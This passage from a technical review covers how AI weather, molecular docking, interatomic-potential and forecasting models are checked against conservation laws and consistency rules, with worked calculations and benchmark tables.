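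HRES supplies its own surface pressure. Where a model gives only sea-level pressure, as GraphCast and Pangu-Weather apparently do, the researchers estimated surface pressure from the height of the ground and a standard temperature profile. At 1,000 metres, a sea-level pressure of 1,013 hPa becomes about 899 hPa. They tested this method on HRES by comparing the results with those from its own surface pressure. The two dry-air drift rates matched over 240 hours, at 0.0003% a day, but over 12 hours the estimated pressure gave 0.0144% instead of 0.0004%. GraphCast's 12-hour drift of +0.0091% could therefore come entirely from estimating the surface pressure.

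NeuralGCM's near-perfect dry-air score is much less informative. The archive has neither kind of pressure for this model, so Kasteleyn and colleagues used ERA5's surface pressure at each forecast time. Only the water vapour in the dry-mass calculation came from NeuralGCM. A version that lost 1% of its air every day would have received the same score if its humidity hadn't changed. Kasteleyn and colleagues acknowledge that this is no longer a strict test of the model's own budget. NeuralGCM can supply a surface pressure, according to *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models* (2026), although two later versions don't. A proper test of the original should therefore be possible.

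### Errors in the reference

ERA5 doesn't conserve mass or energy exactly either. Every 12 hours, ECMWF's system adjusts the model's state to fit new observations. *ACE2* (2024) explains that this can change the humidity without any matching evaporation or rain. *FlowCast-ODE* (2025) found jumps in ERA5's energy at the boundaries between these 12-hour windows. Later processing can add more errors. *The Alpha–Omega Problem in the Assessments of Atmospheric Power* (2026) lists interpolation between levels and gaps between saved times among the causes.

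ERA5's errors in dry air mass and water are probably too small to explain GraphCast's drift. *ACE2* reports that the average surface pressure due to dry air in ERA5 fluctuates by about 10 Pa after 1979, a third of what GraphCast loses in ten days. ERA5's water budget can be off by up to 0.5 millimetres a day at a single time step, but the average error is below 0.005 millimetres a day, about a tenth of GraphCast's gain.

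Over short periods, however, the choice of reference matters. HRES's 12-hour water drift was −0.20% a day relative to ERA5 but only −0.06% relative to the analyses from which ECMWF starts its forecasts. Over 240 hours, both comparisons gave −0.10%.

A model can also get a good score by reproducing the reference's errors. If ERA5 gained water for no physical reason during some period, a model that gained the same amount would show no drift relative to ERA5, while one that conserved water would appear to be drying out.

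### Errors that cancel

HRES solves physical equations, but its energy drifts more than four times as fast as GraphCast's. If all of the drift appeared as a temperature change, HRES would cool the atmosphere by roughly 0.26°C in ten days and GraphCast by 0.06°C. Kasteleyn and colleagues point out that forecasting centres optimise models like HRES for accuracy over the coming days rather than for closed budgets over long periods.

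GraphCast's energy drift is small partly because two errors cancel. Latent heat makes up about 2.4% of the atmosphere's total energy, so a water gain of 0.18% a day adds about 0.0044% a day to that total. The total still fell by 0.0023% a day, so the other forms of energy must have lost about 0.0067% of the total a day. The same rough calculation for HRES, which lost water, gives a loss of about 0.0077%. Without latent heat, the two models' energy drifts are similar.

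Errors in different places can cancel too. A forecast that made the pressure 10 hPa too high over Europe and 10 hPa too low over an equal area of the Pacific would still have the right total mass of air. A local budget would catch many such errors, because the amount of dry air above a place can change only when winds carry air in or out. But a tester has to estimate these flows from winds at a limited number of heights, usually saved every six hours, so even a perfect forecast's local budget would not quite balance.

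*Toward Trustworthy Short-Range Forecasts with AFNO* (2026) uses a simpler local check on an AI model's forecasts of atmospheric rivers, long bands of moist air. It compares the largest horizontal divergence, the rate at which air spreads out, at each of three heights with a threshold. The forecasts stayed below the threshold on average. This rules out some absurd winds, but it doesn't establish that mass is conserved, since air can spread out horizontally while more air sinks or rises to replace it. Overly smooth winds would also pass the check more easily than realistic ones.

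Maps can reveal local faults that a global average hides. *FastNet* (2025) calculated and mapped winds from a baseline AI model's pressure forecast for Storm Ciarán, which hit north-western Europe in November 2023. The map had a honeycomb pattern with no physical cause.

### Hydrostatic and geostrophic balance

Relations between temperature, pressure and wind provide another kind of local check. In hydrostatic balance, the upward push of air pressure supports the weight of the air. Warm air takes up more space, so the temperature of a layer determines its thickness. Between the heights where the pressure is 850 and 500 hPa, the relation is

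Φ₅₀₀ − Φ₈₅₀ = R × T × ln(850/500).

Φ is geopotential, which is height multiplied by g. R is the gas constant for dry air, 287.05 in standard units, and T is the layer's average temperature in kelvins, with a small correction for moisture. If T is 265 K, or about −8°C, the layer must be 4,116 metres thick. A one-degree error in T would leave a mismatch of about 152 m²/s², or 15.5 metres.

Geostrophic balance links wind to pressure. Away from the equator, the force from differences in pressure and the Coriolis force, which comes from the Earth's rotation, nearly cancel in large weather systems. The wind that would balance them exactly is

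eastward wind = −(1/f) × (change in Φ per metre northwards),

northward wind = (1/f) × (change in Φ per metre eastwards),

where f is twice the Earth's rotation rate times the sine of the latitude. At 45° north, if the height of the 500 hPa surface falls by 60 metres over 500 kilometres northwards, the geostrophic wind blows from the west at about 11 metres per second. A forecast with a light easterly wind there would probably be wrong.

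Neither relation is exact, since real winds depart from geostrophic balance near storms, and air accelerates upwards in thunderclouds. Kasteleyn and colleagues therefore calculate the typical mismatch in a forecast and subtract the typical mismatch in ERA5. Zero is the ideal score, and a negative one means that the forecast is closer to exact balance than ERA5. They also measure effective resolution, the wavelength at which a forecast retains less than half of ERA5's wind energy. A larger value means a blurrier forecast:

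| Model | Geostrophic score at 240 hours (m/s) | Hydrostatic score at 240 hours (m²/s²) | Effective resolution at 12 hours (km) | Effective resolution at 240 hours (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 0.17 | −1.67 | 112 | 112 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.76 | −12.26 | 269 | 505 |
| GraphCast | 2.08 | −19.45 | 320 | 1,127 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.50 | −11.92 | 315 | 315 |
| FuXi | 28.79 | −33.63 | 334 | 3,128 |

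FuXi's winds may be wrong by less than its geostrophic score of 29 metres per second, because the score is calculated from differences between neighbouring grid points, which magnify small irregularities. At 45° north, an error of one metre in the height difference between points 28 kilometres apart changes the geostrophic wind by 3.4 metres per second. The researchers suspect that such grid-scale noise affected the score, because FuXi's forecasts also contain too much energy at small scales.

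### When a forecast is too balanced

GraphCast's hydrostatic score of −19.45 corresponds to only about 0.13°C. The negative sign means that GraphCast's mismatch is smaller than ERA5's, which suggests a fault even though it might look like a strength. Developers usually train these models to minimise the average error at each point. A model that predicts a storm slightly in the wrong place is penalised twice, once for missing the real storm and once for predicting a false one, so a blurred average of the possible storms is penalised less. Blurring also reduces the mismatch by removing some of the small, sharp features where the atmosphere departs from hydrostatic balance.

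*Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) tested this explanation for geostrophic balance. The models GraphCast and Aurora were slightly closer to balance than ERA5 at most heights, and a third, ArchesWeather, was much closer. Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers smoothed ERA5 to the same degree.

Smoothing can't fully explain the hydrostatic scores, though. NeuralGCM's score also fell well below zero, but its effective resolution stayed at the limit of its grid. Its physics solver assumes hydrostatic balance, while ERA5 departs from that balance mainly because of interpolation and the adjustments to fit observations. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) puts this departure at around 0.1°C at 500 hPa, similar in size to GraphCast's difference from ERA5. A forecast without those artefacts should score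 below zero, so a tester also needs to check the effective resolution before concluding that a negative score means blurring.

Concern about forecasts that are too balanced goes back to *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023), a study of Pangu-Weather published in a journal in 2024. As the forecasts went further ahead, the part of the wind that departs from geostrophic balance became too weak relative to the balanced part, and horizontal divergence became too weak relative to rotation. Bonavita calculated vertical motion from the forecast winds, since air that spreads out or comes together must sink or rise. This motion was about 40% weaker than in physics-based forecasts at ERA5's resolution, which matters because rising air produces rain.

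Bonavita's results for Pangu-Weather seem to conflict with those of Kasteleyn and colleagues. In Bonavita's profiles, the model's winds were too close to geostrophic balance, but its positive score in *PhysMetrics.Weather* means that its winds were further from balance than ERA5's. The different measures may explain the conflict. Bonavita compared the average strengths of the two parts of the wind, while Kasteleyn and colleagues squared the mismatch at each point, which gives more weight to a few large errors. Bonavita's wind profiles also covered only three days in September 2023.

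A forecast can have wind and pressure in balance and still be badly wrong. *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?* (2023) examined AI forecasts of Storm Ciarán that underestimated the strongest winds. The researchers could not conclude that the models had failed to keep wind and pressure in balance, and errors in the gradients and curvature of the pressure pattern were the more likely cause. A balance check would pass a forecast in which the storm's winds and pressure gradients were both too weak by the same proportion.

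### Newer models

Kasteleyn and colleagues tested AI models from 2022 to 2024, and few newer models seem to have had the same budget test. There is a partial result for MOSAIC, a model designed to avoid blurring (Zhdanov, Lucic and colleagues, 2026, *(Sparse) Attention to the Details*). Its global average sea-level pressure fell by 0.086 hPa over ten days, while GraphCast's loss of dry air is equivalent to a fall of 0.31 hPa. The comparison is rough because sea-level pressure also includes the weight of water vapour and, over high ground, of imaginary air between the ground and sea level.

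Training methods affect whether a model loses or gains energy. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) found that most models trained to minimise squared error lose energy as a forecast proceeds, while FourCastNet 3 gains it. FourCastNet 3's developers trained it on a score for whole sets of possible forecasts, which does not reward predicting their blurred average. Testers should therefore check for both energy losses and gains.

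*Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) applies hydrostatic, geostrophic and continuity checks to the Bris model. It tests both the original forecasts and smoothed versions to separate large-scale imbalance from small-scale detail. The paper describes these checks as an incomplete test of physical consistency.

Another test is to put accurate temperatures into a flawed starting state and check whether the model's other variables improve. Meteorologists proposed it in 1969 for conventional models, and *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) applied it to four AI models. In Aurora, accurate temperatures reduced the error in the height of the 500 hPa surface by 66–82%, depending on latitude. In FourCastNet's second version, they reduced it by 19–40%. This suggests that both models have learned some of the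 link between temperature and the thickness of air layers, and that Aurora has learned more of it. Unlike the dry-air check, this test needs accurate reference data.

### Drift and forecast accuracy

A drift in dry mass proves only a small error. If the starting mass was right, GraphCast's loss of dry mass means the dry-air pressure after ten days is wrong by at least 0.31 hPa somewhere. Forecasts can be wrong by far more without violating any budget. Bonavita gives the example of Typhoon Doksuri in July 2023, for which Pangu-Weather predicted a minimum pressure of 986 hPa five and a half days ahead. The actual minimum was 944 hPa, and HRES predicted 957 hPa.

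Kasteleyn and colleagues also checked whether Pangu-Weather's forecasts were less accurate on days when they were less physically consistent. For dry-air drift, the rank correlations with two standard measures of error ranged from −0.23 to 0.14. The highest correlation for any of their measures was 0.49, for the distribution of wind energy across scales. They conclude that the checks measure something that ordinary accuracy scores miss. These weak correlations for drift also mean that a forecaster can't use it to decide which of Pangu-Weather's forecasts to trust. The comparisons between language models instead tested whether more consistent models are more accurate, and four or five weather models are too few to test that.

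An ocean forecast can do well on one kind of score and poorly on the other. *A Multidimensional Evaluation Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Based Ocean State Forecasts* (2026) calculates the geostrophic mismatch between sea level and surface currents from a forecast alone. The Skyocean model had relatively small errors in sea level but a substantial mismatch. Someone who needs only the sea level could reasonably use its forecast, but predicting where an oil slick will drift also requires knowing whether the currents are right.

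## AI models of molecules: geometry and energy conservation

AI models that predict how a drug molecule sits in a protein can put most of its atoms close to the right places but give it a shape that the real molecule could not have. Models that predict the forces between atoms can have small average errors and still produce simulations in which energy appears from nothing.

### Checking the shape of a docked molecule

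Many drugs work by binding to a protein. Chemists call the small molecule a ligand, its position and shape in the protein a pose, and the prediction of poses docking. To score a pose, they compare it with the one measured in a crystal, using the root-mean-square deviation

RMSD = √((d₁² + … + dₙ²) / n),

where dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of atom i, and hydrogen atoms don't count. A pose usually counts as accurate if the RMSD is at most 2 ångströms (Å). One ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

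The RMSD can hide a serious error. Suppose a model places 28 of a ligand's 30 atoms perfectly but swaps a fluorine and a carbon that are about 2.4 Å apart and attached to the same central carbon. The RMSD is only √(2 × 2.4² / 30), or about 0.6 Å. But if the central carbon has four different neighbours, the swap reverses its handedness, producing a different molecule.

Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, introduced software that checks for such errors. These are its main tests:

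| Check | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Chemical identity | Same formula, bonds and handedness as the intended molecule |
| Bond lengths and angles | No more than 25% outside the expected range |
| Flat rings and double bonds | All atoms within 0.25 Å of a shared plane |
| Overlap within the ligand | Unbonded atoms at least 80% of the expected minimum distance apart |
| Energy | At most 100 times the average for 50 computed shapes of the same molecule |
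| Distance to the protein | At least 75% of the sum of the two atoms' radii |
| Overlap with the protein | Less than 7.5% of the ligand's volume |

A pose that passes every check is called "PB-valid". The checks require the ligand's identity, which the user already knows, but not its measured pose.

Only the first row is an exact rule. The other limits are conventions, because bonds stretch and rings bend slightly. Buttenschoen and colleagues set them so that nearly all the measured ligands in their test sets pass. Earlier researchers had used a limit of 7 for the energy ratio, and about 95% of measured ligands in a large database met that limit. The limit of 100 rejects only one ligand in each of the two test sets. A valid pose may still have sizeable errors, since a carbon–carbon bond that should be 1.54 Å long can pass at 1.9 Å. A small overlap with the protein doesn't prove an error,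 because an earlier study found clashes in 81 of 305 high-quality crystal structures.

### Accurate poses that fail

Buttenschoen and colleagues tested five AI methods and two conventional docking programs, Gold and AutoDock Vina, on 85 well-known protein–ligand pairs. The counts below follow from their published percentages:

| Method | Accurate poses | Accurate and valid | Accurate poses that fail a check |
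|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDock (AI) | 61 | 40 | 34% |
| TankBind (AI) | 50 | 5 | 90% |
| Uni-Mol (AI) | 38 | 10 | 74% |
| Gold | 57 | 54 | 5% |
| AutoDock Vina | 49 | 48 | 2% |

DiffDock was the best method when poses were judged by distance alone, but Gold was the best when they also had to pass the checks. TankBind often got the handedness or the arrangement around double bonds wrong, and Uni-Mol often got bond lengths wrong. On 308 newer pairs that weren't in the AI methods' training data, DiffDock produced an accurate and valid pose for 12%, compared with 55% for Gold and 58% for Vina.

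Newer models predict the structure of the protein and the ligand together, and they do much better. *Pearl* (2025), a developer's report on its own model, gives the share of cases with an accurate and valid pose on two test sets:

| Model | Runs N' Poses | PoseBusters set |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl | 85.2% | 84.7% |
| AlphaFold 3 | 74.4% | 60.4% |
| Boltz-1x | 74.3% | 74.2% |

Most of these figures are success rates for the best of five poses. AlphaFold 3's 60.4% is based only on the pose with the highest model confidence, so that column exaggerates AlphaFold 3's disadvantage.

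Adding the validity checks lowered Pearl's success rate by 0.7% on the first set and 0.4% on the second. A best-of-five score can't establish the developer's conclusion that almost all of Pearl's poses are physically plausible, because a case still counts as a success if the model returns two accurate poses and one of them has a clash. The share of individual poses that fail the checks could therefore be higher than these drops.

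The table also doesn't show how many of AlphaFold 3's accurate poses fail the checks. Separate averages for accuracy and validity wouldn't show this either, as *Blitz* (2026) notes about its own results. If 80% of poses are accurate and 80% are valid, anywhere from 60% to 80% could be both. According to *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026), the Runs N' Poses benchmark includes predicted structures and PoseBusters results for AlphaFold 3 and five other models, so anyone can count the overlap.

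Conventions also differ between papers. *BioEmu2* (2026) requires a ligand to be within 2 Å and to score above 0.8 on a measure of how well the model reproduces the ligand's surroundings. Its separate geometry check covers only large molecules such as proteins. It doesn't check the ligand's internal shape or its clashes with the protein, so a structure could pass it and still fail PoseBusters.

### Whether the molecule binds

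Every ligand in these test sets came from a crystal in which it was bound to the protein, so the tests don't show whether a method can recognise a molecule that doesn't bind. A docking program will return a pose for such a molecule too, and the pose may be valid.

Drug designers have to predict the strength of binding separately. *From Benchmark to Bench* (2026) describes tasks in which a candidate molecule must have a valid pose, and a predicted binding strength is one of the goals. The researchers compared the strengths predicted by Boltz-2, which models the protein and ligand together, with those from a model based on ligands alone. The predictions agreed well for only one of four proteins and did not agree for two others. For the fourth, both models identified strong binders but disagreed about the most and least active molecules. A valid pose doesn't show which model's prediction, if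 either, is right.

### Work around a closed path

A pose shows where atoms are at a single moment. To study how they move, chemists use molecular dynamics, which calculates the force on every atom, works out where the atoms will be about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) later, and repeats this up to millions of times. Calculating the forces with quantum mechanics is slow, so researchers train AI models to predict them.

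Many of these models predict the potential energy E of an arrangement of atoms R and calculate the forces from its slope:

F = −∇E(R).

The work these forces do as the atoms move from arrangement A to arrangement B is E(A) − E(B), whichever path they take, so the total work is zero if the atoms return to A. Physicists call forces with this property conservative. The property holds even if the model's energies are badly wrong.

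A direct-force model predicts forces without calculating them from an energy, so these forces can do net work around a closed path. Suppose an atom moves around a square with sides of 1 ångström (Å). The model predicts a rightward force of 0.10 electronvolts (eV) per Å along the bottom edge and 0.08 eV/Å along the top, with no vertical force on the other two sides. The atom gains 0.10 eV moving right along the bottom and loses 0.08 eV moving back along the top. It gains 0.02 eV on every lap, which no real force between atoms could provide.

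If the true force is 0.09 eV/Å on both edges, each prediction is off by only 0.01 eV/Å. The lower bound on errors from linear constraints applies here too. Dividing the work by the length of the path, 4 Å, shows that some force along it must be wrong by at least 0.005 eV/Å. An error this small would barely affect an accuracy score, but it can accumulate over millions of simulation steps.

The rule also has a local form. If forces come from an energy, then for any two coordinates a and b,

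∂Fₐ/∂R_b = ∂F_b/∂Rₐ,

because both sides equal the same second derivative of the energy, with a minus sign. In the square, the rightward force falls by 0.02 eV/Å for each ångström upwards, but the upward force doesn't change as the atom moves right, so the two sides differ.

Removing other errors from direct forces doesn't guarantee this symmetry. The developers of *Orb* (2024), an early general-purpose direct-force model, subtracted any net force and any net twisting force from its predictions. They described the second step as equivalent to making the forces irrotational, a property of conservative forces. But *Machine-Learned Potentials for Solvation Modeling* (2025) explains that these corrections apply to the system as a whole and don't make a force field conservative. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) notes that developers can still build this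 constraint into a direct model.

### Simulations that heat themselves

Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024), in *The dark side of the forces*, measured the problem in liquid water. They put all the derivatives of the forces in a matrix J and calculated

λ = ‖(J − Jᵀ)/2‖ / ‖J‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 for conservative forces and 1 for forces with no conservative part. They also rotated and deformed one water molecule, returned it to its starting position, and added up the work. Finally, they simulated water at constant energy. With no heat entering or leaving, the sum of kinetic and potential energy must stay the same, so a steady rise in temperature reveals energy that the forces have created.

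| Direct-force model | λ | Work around the loop (meV) | Heating in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORB-v2 | 0.015 | 15 | About 70°C per picosecond |
| EquiformerV2 | 0.017 | −241 | Similar to PET-NC |
| PET-NC | 0.004 | 132 | About 7°C per picosecond |
| SOAP-BPNN-NC | 0.032 | −410 | Much faster than the others |

A picosecond is 1,000 femtoseconds, so at PET-NC's rate, water at room temperature would pass 100°C in about 10 picoseconds. The conservative models did no net work around the loop, and their temperatures stayed stable.

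ORB did the least work around the loop but heated the water ten times as fast as PET-NC. The work done around one loop can therefore prove that forces aren't conservative, but it is a poor measure of the consequences. Bigi and colleagues consider the choice of path arbitrary and the heating more relevant. ORB was also at a disadvantage because, unlike PET-NC, it wasn't trained on this water data.

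Most simulations can hide the error because they use a thermostat, an algorithm that keeps the temperature near a target. Bigi and colleagues found that water simulated with ORB was still 51°C too hot on average under a weak thermostat that acts on each atom. The strongest setting reduced the excess to 0.4°C. In tests with PET-NC, however, that setting made the water diffuse about five times more slowly, so a simulation would need to run longer and would lose the speed advantage of direct forces.

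Another thermostat adjusts all the atoms together and disturbs their motion less. With it, ORB's average temperature was within 1°C of the target, but the hydrogen atoms were 36°C too hot and the oxygen atoms 70°C too cold. In equilibrium, both must have the same temperature. The average was close to the target only because these errors cancelled, as errors also did in the energy budgets of weather models.

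### Accuracy and other causes of drift

PET-NC's average force error was 28% higher than that of its conservative counterpart, so lower accuracy might explain part of the heating. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, compared direct and conservative versions of one model. Their errors on inorganic materials were almost equal, at 43.6 meV/Å for the direct version and 44.0 for the conservative one. In 81 simulations of inorganic materials and seven of organic molecules, each lasting 100 picoseconds, energy drifted significantly with the direct version and stayed nearly constant with the conservative one.

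However, drift doesn't prove that a model predicts its forces directly. Fu and colleagues also tested a conservative version that limited how many of its nearest neighbours each atom could interact with. When one neighbour replaces another, the energy can jump. This version also failed to conserve energy, although its force error was only 44.1 meV/Å. *ALIGNN 2.0* (2026) reports that incomplete training can cause drift too. The energy of a model whose training was stopped early drifted more than 100 times as fast as that of the fully trained version.

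The time step adds its own error. For a standard method of moving the atoms and a sufficiently smooth energy, Fu and colleagues give the bound

|energy change| ≤ CΔt² + C_N Δtᴺ T,

where Δt is the time step and T is the simulated time. N depends on how smooth the energy is, and C and C_N are constants. The first term is a fluctuation that doesn't grow, and the second is a possible drift. In a conservative model tested by *EquiFiLM* (2026), the energy moved within a band 0.18 meV per atom wide, but its average changed by at most 0.010 meV per atom over 1.5 picoseconds. A tester should therefore look for a slope rather than any movement, and repeat the run with a shorter time step. That shrinks errors caused by the step but not the net work of non-conservative forces.

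### The case for direct forces

According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), calculating forces from the slope of the energy takes two to three times as long as predicting them directly. The paper says that whether the faster method is worth the inconsistency between forces and energy depends on the application.

*Orb-v3* (Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues, 2025), a developer's report, makes the strongest case for direct forces. For 1,000 atoms, the direct model ran 125 steps a second, compared with 28 for a conservative version that treated neighbours the same way. The direct version limited to 20 neighbours ran 217 steps a second and could handle 100,000 atoms on a single processor, a size at which the conservative models ran out of memory.

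Their direct models also predicted vibrations well. The average error in a material's highest vibration frequency, expressed as a temperature, was 10 kelvins for the direct model, 7 for the conservative one, and 17 for MACE-OMAT-0, a conservative model from another team. In the same kind of test, Fu and colleagues had found an error of 309 kelvins for an earlier direct Orb model. Larger training sets can therefore teach a direct model much of what the constraint would guarantee. But these tests use small movements around a stable arrangement, so errors have less chance to build up than in a long simulation.

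Users can also combine the two kinds of force. Bigi and colleagues trained one model to predict both, used the direct forces at every step and corrected them with the conservative ones every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation. The run took about 20% longer than one with direct forces alone, while a fully conservative run took 90% longer. With a correction only every 16 steps, the simulation became unstable.

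### Scoring exact rules

In October 2026, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, applied 14 such tests to 64 models without any new quantum-mechanical calculations. Some test whether forces match the slope of the energy, and others whether rotating a group of atoms leaves its energy unchanged. The target of each test is exact, but the score depends on a convention:

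score = exp(−d/s),

where d is the deviation from the target and s is a scale that the researchers chose for each test. A deviation equal to s scores 0.37, and halving s would lower that to 0.14. Numerical precision also affects the scores. On the test that compares forces with energy along a bond, the direct version of Orb-v3 scored 0.21 and the conservative version 0.82, although conservative forces should in theory score 1. Hänseroth and Dreßler warn that models using lower-precision arithmetic can lose points for rounding.

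They adapted a conservative model to molybdenum disulfide, a layered crystal, in three ways. The version with the lowest force error, 0.055 eV/Å, had an overall score of 0.04, compared with 0.91 before the adaptation. When they used this version to simulate a related crystal made of sulfur rings, the crystal heated to nearly 2,000 kelvins within 100 steps and the simulation broke down at step 140. The original model and the other two adapted versions completed all 10,000 steps. The failed version still passed the test that compares forces with energy, because its forces came from an energy function. Other tests exposed the problem, including one that checks whether the interaction among three atoms disappears when one of them moves far away. This was one failure among four models on one material, so it doesn't establish how often a low score predicts a breakdown.

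A high score is easier to misread, because even a formula that describes real materials poorly can earn one. The Lennard-Jones potential, a simple formula of this kind that predates AI models, scored 0.99. To check whether a model describes a particular material, researchers have to compare it with experiments or quantum-mechanical simulations. *Dyna-Mat* (2026) compared 15 models with quantum-mechanical simulations and found that, even when the force error was low, the simulated atoms settled into a qualitatively wrong arrangement for some materials.

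## Experiments that force estimates to satisfy the constraints

Calculating forces from an energy function stops a simulated material from heating up on its own, but it doesn't necessarily make the forces more accurate. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, the conservative model, which calculates forces this way, had almost the same force errors as a model that predicts forces directly. Researchers have run similar experiments on forecasts, weather models and language models, which show how much removing the violations reduces error.

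The three main ways to remove violations are correcting a model's answers afterwards, penalising violations during training, and building in the rule so that the model can't break it. Correction works on any model but leaves the model as incoherent as before. A penalty changes the model, though some violations usually remain. A built-in rule removes them all, but someone has to write the rule as a calculation, which is straightforward for the mass of the air and much harder for the links between sentences.

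### Correcting answers with linked questions

Paleka and colleagues built a correction tool called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it generates a related one, such as the negation, and puts both questions to an ordinary language model. It then calculates how the trader in their market metric would change the two probabilities, and returns the new probability for the original question. If the model assigns 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, the tool returns 0.449 for the event.

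The tool's answers can still be inconsistent with each other, because it writes a new linked question each time. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The tool combines the first two answers to return about 0.55 for the original question, and the last two to return about 0.65 for the paraphrase, so the gap is still 0.1. The tool can also be applied to its own corrected answers, but with linked pairs each extra round doubles the number of questions the underlying model has to answer, to 16 after four rounds.

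The team tried up to four rounds of correction with GPT-4o-mini, using negations, paraphrases and the law of total probability. Correcting for a rule made the forecasts more consistent on that rule, and further rounds helped more. As the researchers had expected, the gain was largest for negation and smallest for the law of total probability, partly because a question has one obvious negation but many other events that the tool could link to it. Correcting for both negations and paraphrases made the forecasts more consistent on both. But the corrected forecasts weren't reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate. The results are preliminary because cost limited the team to a few versions of the tool.

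### Why a guaranteed improvement can disappear

The lack of any reliable gain in accuracy is compatible with Predd and colleagues' theorem that some coherent forecast always scores better than an incoherent one, because the theorem guarantees only a better total score across all the linked questions. A user usually wants the answer to just one of them, and that answer can get worse. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6, changing them to 0.45 and 0.55 makes the first answer worse whenever the event happens.

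The guarantee also depends on the scoring rule used to choose the correction. ArbitrageForecaster's trader improves the total logarithmic score, but this can worsen the Brier score, which uses squared errors. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.89 and its negation 0.01, the trader moves them to about 0.966 and 0.034. If the event then doesn't happen, the total squared error rises from 1.772 to 1.866. Moving to 0.94 and 0.06, the pair summing to one that is nearest in squared distance, would have lowered the error to 1.767.

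The guarantee doesn't hold when questions are linked incorrectly. For example, a tool that assumed interest rates must either rise or fall would change accurate forecasts of 25% for a rise and 15% for a cut to 55% and 45%.

Even with valid logical links between the estimates and the right scoring rule, the gain may be too small to notice. If the probabilities given to a statement and its negation add up to 0.1 more or less than one, correcting them improves the Brier score by only 0.0025.

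The accuracy measure can also hide the gain. Dragonevskiy corrected a small model's probabilities for 206 pairs of statements without retraining it. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 61.2% for pairs made up of a statement and its negation, but fell from 50.0% to 46.8% for pairs that worded the same statement in two ways. Both corrections moved the two answers to the nearest coherent pair, so the total squared error must have fallen. But accuracy here presumably means the share of answers on the right side of 50%. If a true statement gets 0.55 in one wording and 0.30 in the other, the correction changes both to 0.425. The total squared error falls from 0.69 to 0.66, but the number of right answers falls from one to none.

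Replacing one estimate with the value that the others imply is not guaranteed to make it more accurate, because this assumes that the others are right. Across the seven models that Potash tested, the implied value was closer to the truth than the direct estimate in only 39% to 49% of cases.

### Repairs that use outside knowledge

FutureSearch had more success with its reviewing model, which revises an agent's forecasts when they seem implausible together. The revisions lowered the Brier scores of all nine agents, by between 0.0003 (the agent built on Claude Opus 5) and 0.0031 (the one built on Claude Sonnet 5). The improvement was statistically significant for the Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol agents and two agents built on GPT-5.5. An improvement of 0.003 is about the gap between the second- and fourth-ranked agents. On the forecasts that the reviewer changed, the average improvement was 0.0048.

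Agents that needed larger revisions tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. FutureSearch takes this as a sign that less consistent agents have more room for improvement. The same pattern would appear if the reviewer knew more than the weaker agents did.

The company's example about Russia shows why logic alone can't explain the gains. The forecasts of 8% for an invasion of any European country other than Ukraine and 7% for an invasion of Austria are coherent, so no revision can do at least as well in every outcome. Suppose the reviewer changes them to 9% and 1%:

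| Outcome | Total squared error before | Total squared error after |
|---|---|---|
| No such invasion | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Invasion of another country but not Austria | 0.851 | 0.828 |
| Invasion of Austria | 1.711 | 1.808 |

The revision helps unless Russia invades Austria. Whether that is a good bet depends on European politics, not on logic.

FutureSearch doesn't report a useful control, in which the same reviewer revises each forecast without seeing the others. If the gains were just as large, consistency would have little to do with them. FutureSearch did prevent one kind of leak by having the reviewer work through the questions in date order, so a revision could draw only on questions the agent might already have seen. However, its search for memorized outcomes tested Opus 5 as a forecaster, not the reviewing model.

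The quality of the reviewer's judgement probably matters a great deal, since Yuan and colleagues' untrained reviewer made GPT-5.1's forecasts less accurate.

### Corrections inside a weather model

Conservation laws are easier to enforce because they don't depend on anyone's reading of a question. Sha and colleagues built corrections into the weather model FuXi. They trained one version with the corrections and one without, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2018, and tested both on 2020 and 2021. After each six-hour step, the corrected version makes four changes in a fixed order:

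1. It sets negative amounts of water and rain to zero.
2. It multiplies the water in the lower atmosphere by one factor, so that the calculated mass of dry air matches its starting value.
3. It multiplies rainfall everywhere by one factor, so that evaporation minus rainfall equals the change in the air's water.
4. It multiplies temperature everywhere by one factor, so that the change in total energy equals the net energy that entered.

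Suppose evaporation adds an average of 0.75 millimetres of water in six hours and the amount of water in the air doesn't change, but the model predicts an average of 0.80 millimetres of rain. The third step multiplies all predicted rainfall by 0.75/0.80, or 0.9375. A forecast of 8 millimetres becomes 7.5, and a forecast of 0.1 becomes about 0.094.

The corrected version conserved mass and energy better and was more accurate both near the ground and higher up. The benefit grew as the forecasts went further ahead. Sha and colleagues found large gains for rainfall, which they attribute to the model producing less excess drizzle. In the main training stage, the corrections added about 10 minutes to each 50-minute pass through the data.

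Multiplying all rainfall by the same factor leaves each place's share of the total unchanged, so it can't alone explain a better balance between drizzle and heavy rain. But the model trained with the corrections in place, so it could learn a different rainfall pattern. Correcting only the finished forecasts might not have produced the same gain.

One of the enforced rules is slightly wrong. Sha and colleagues' calculation uses fixed pressure limits, so keeping the dry air constant also keeps the water constant, whereas the real atmosphere holds more water in some seasons than in others. The error should be small over ten days, but the rule would be unsuitable for simulating a whole year.

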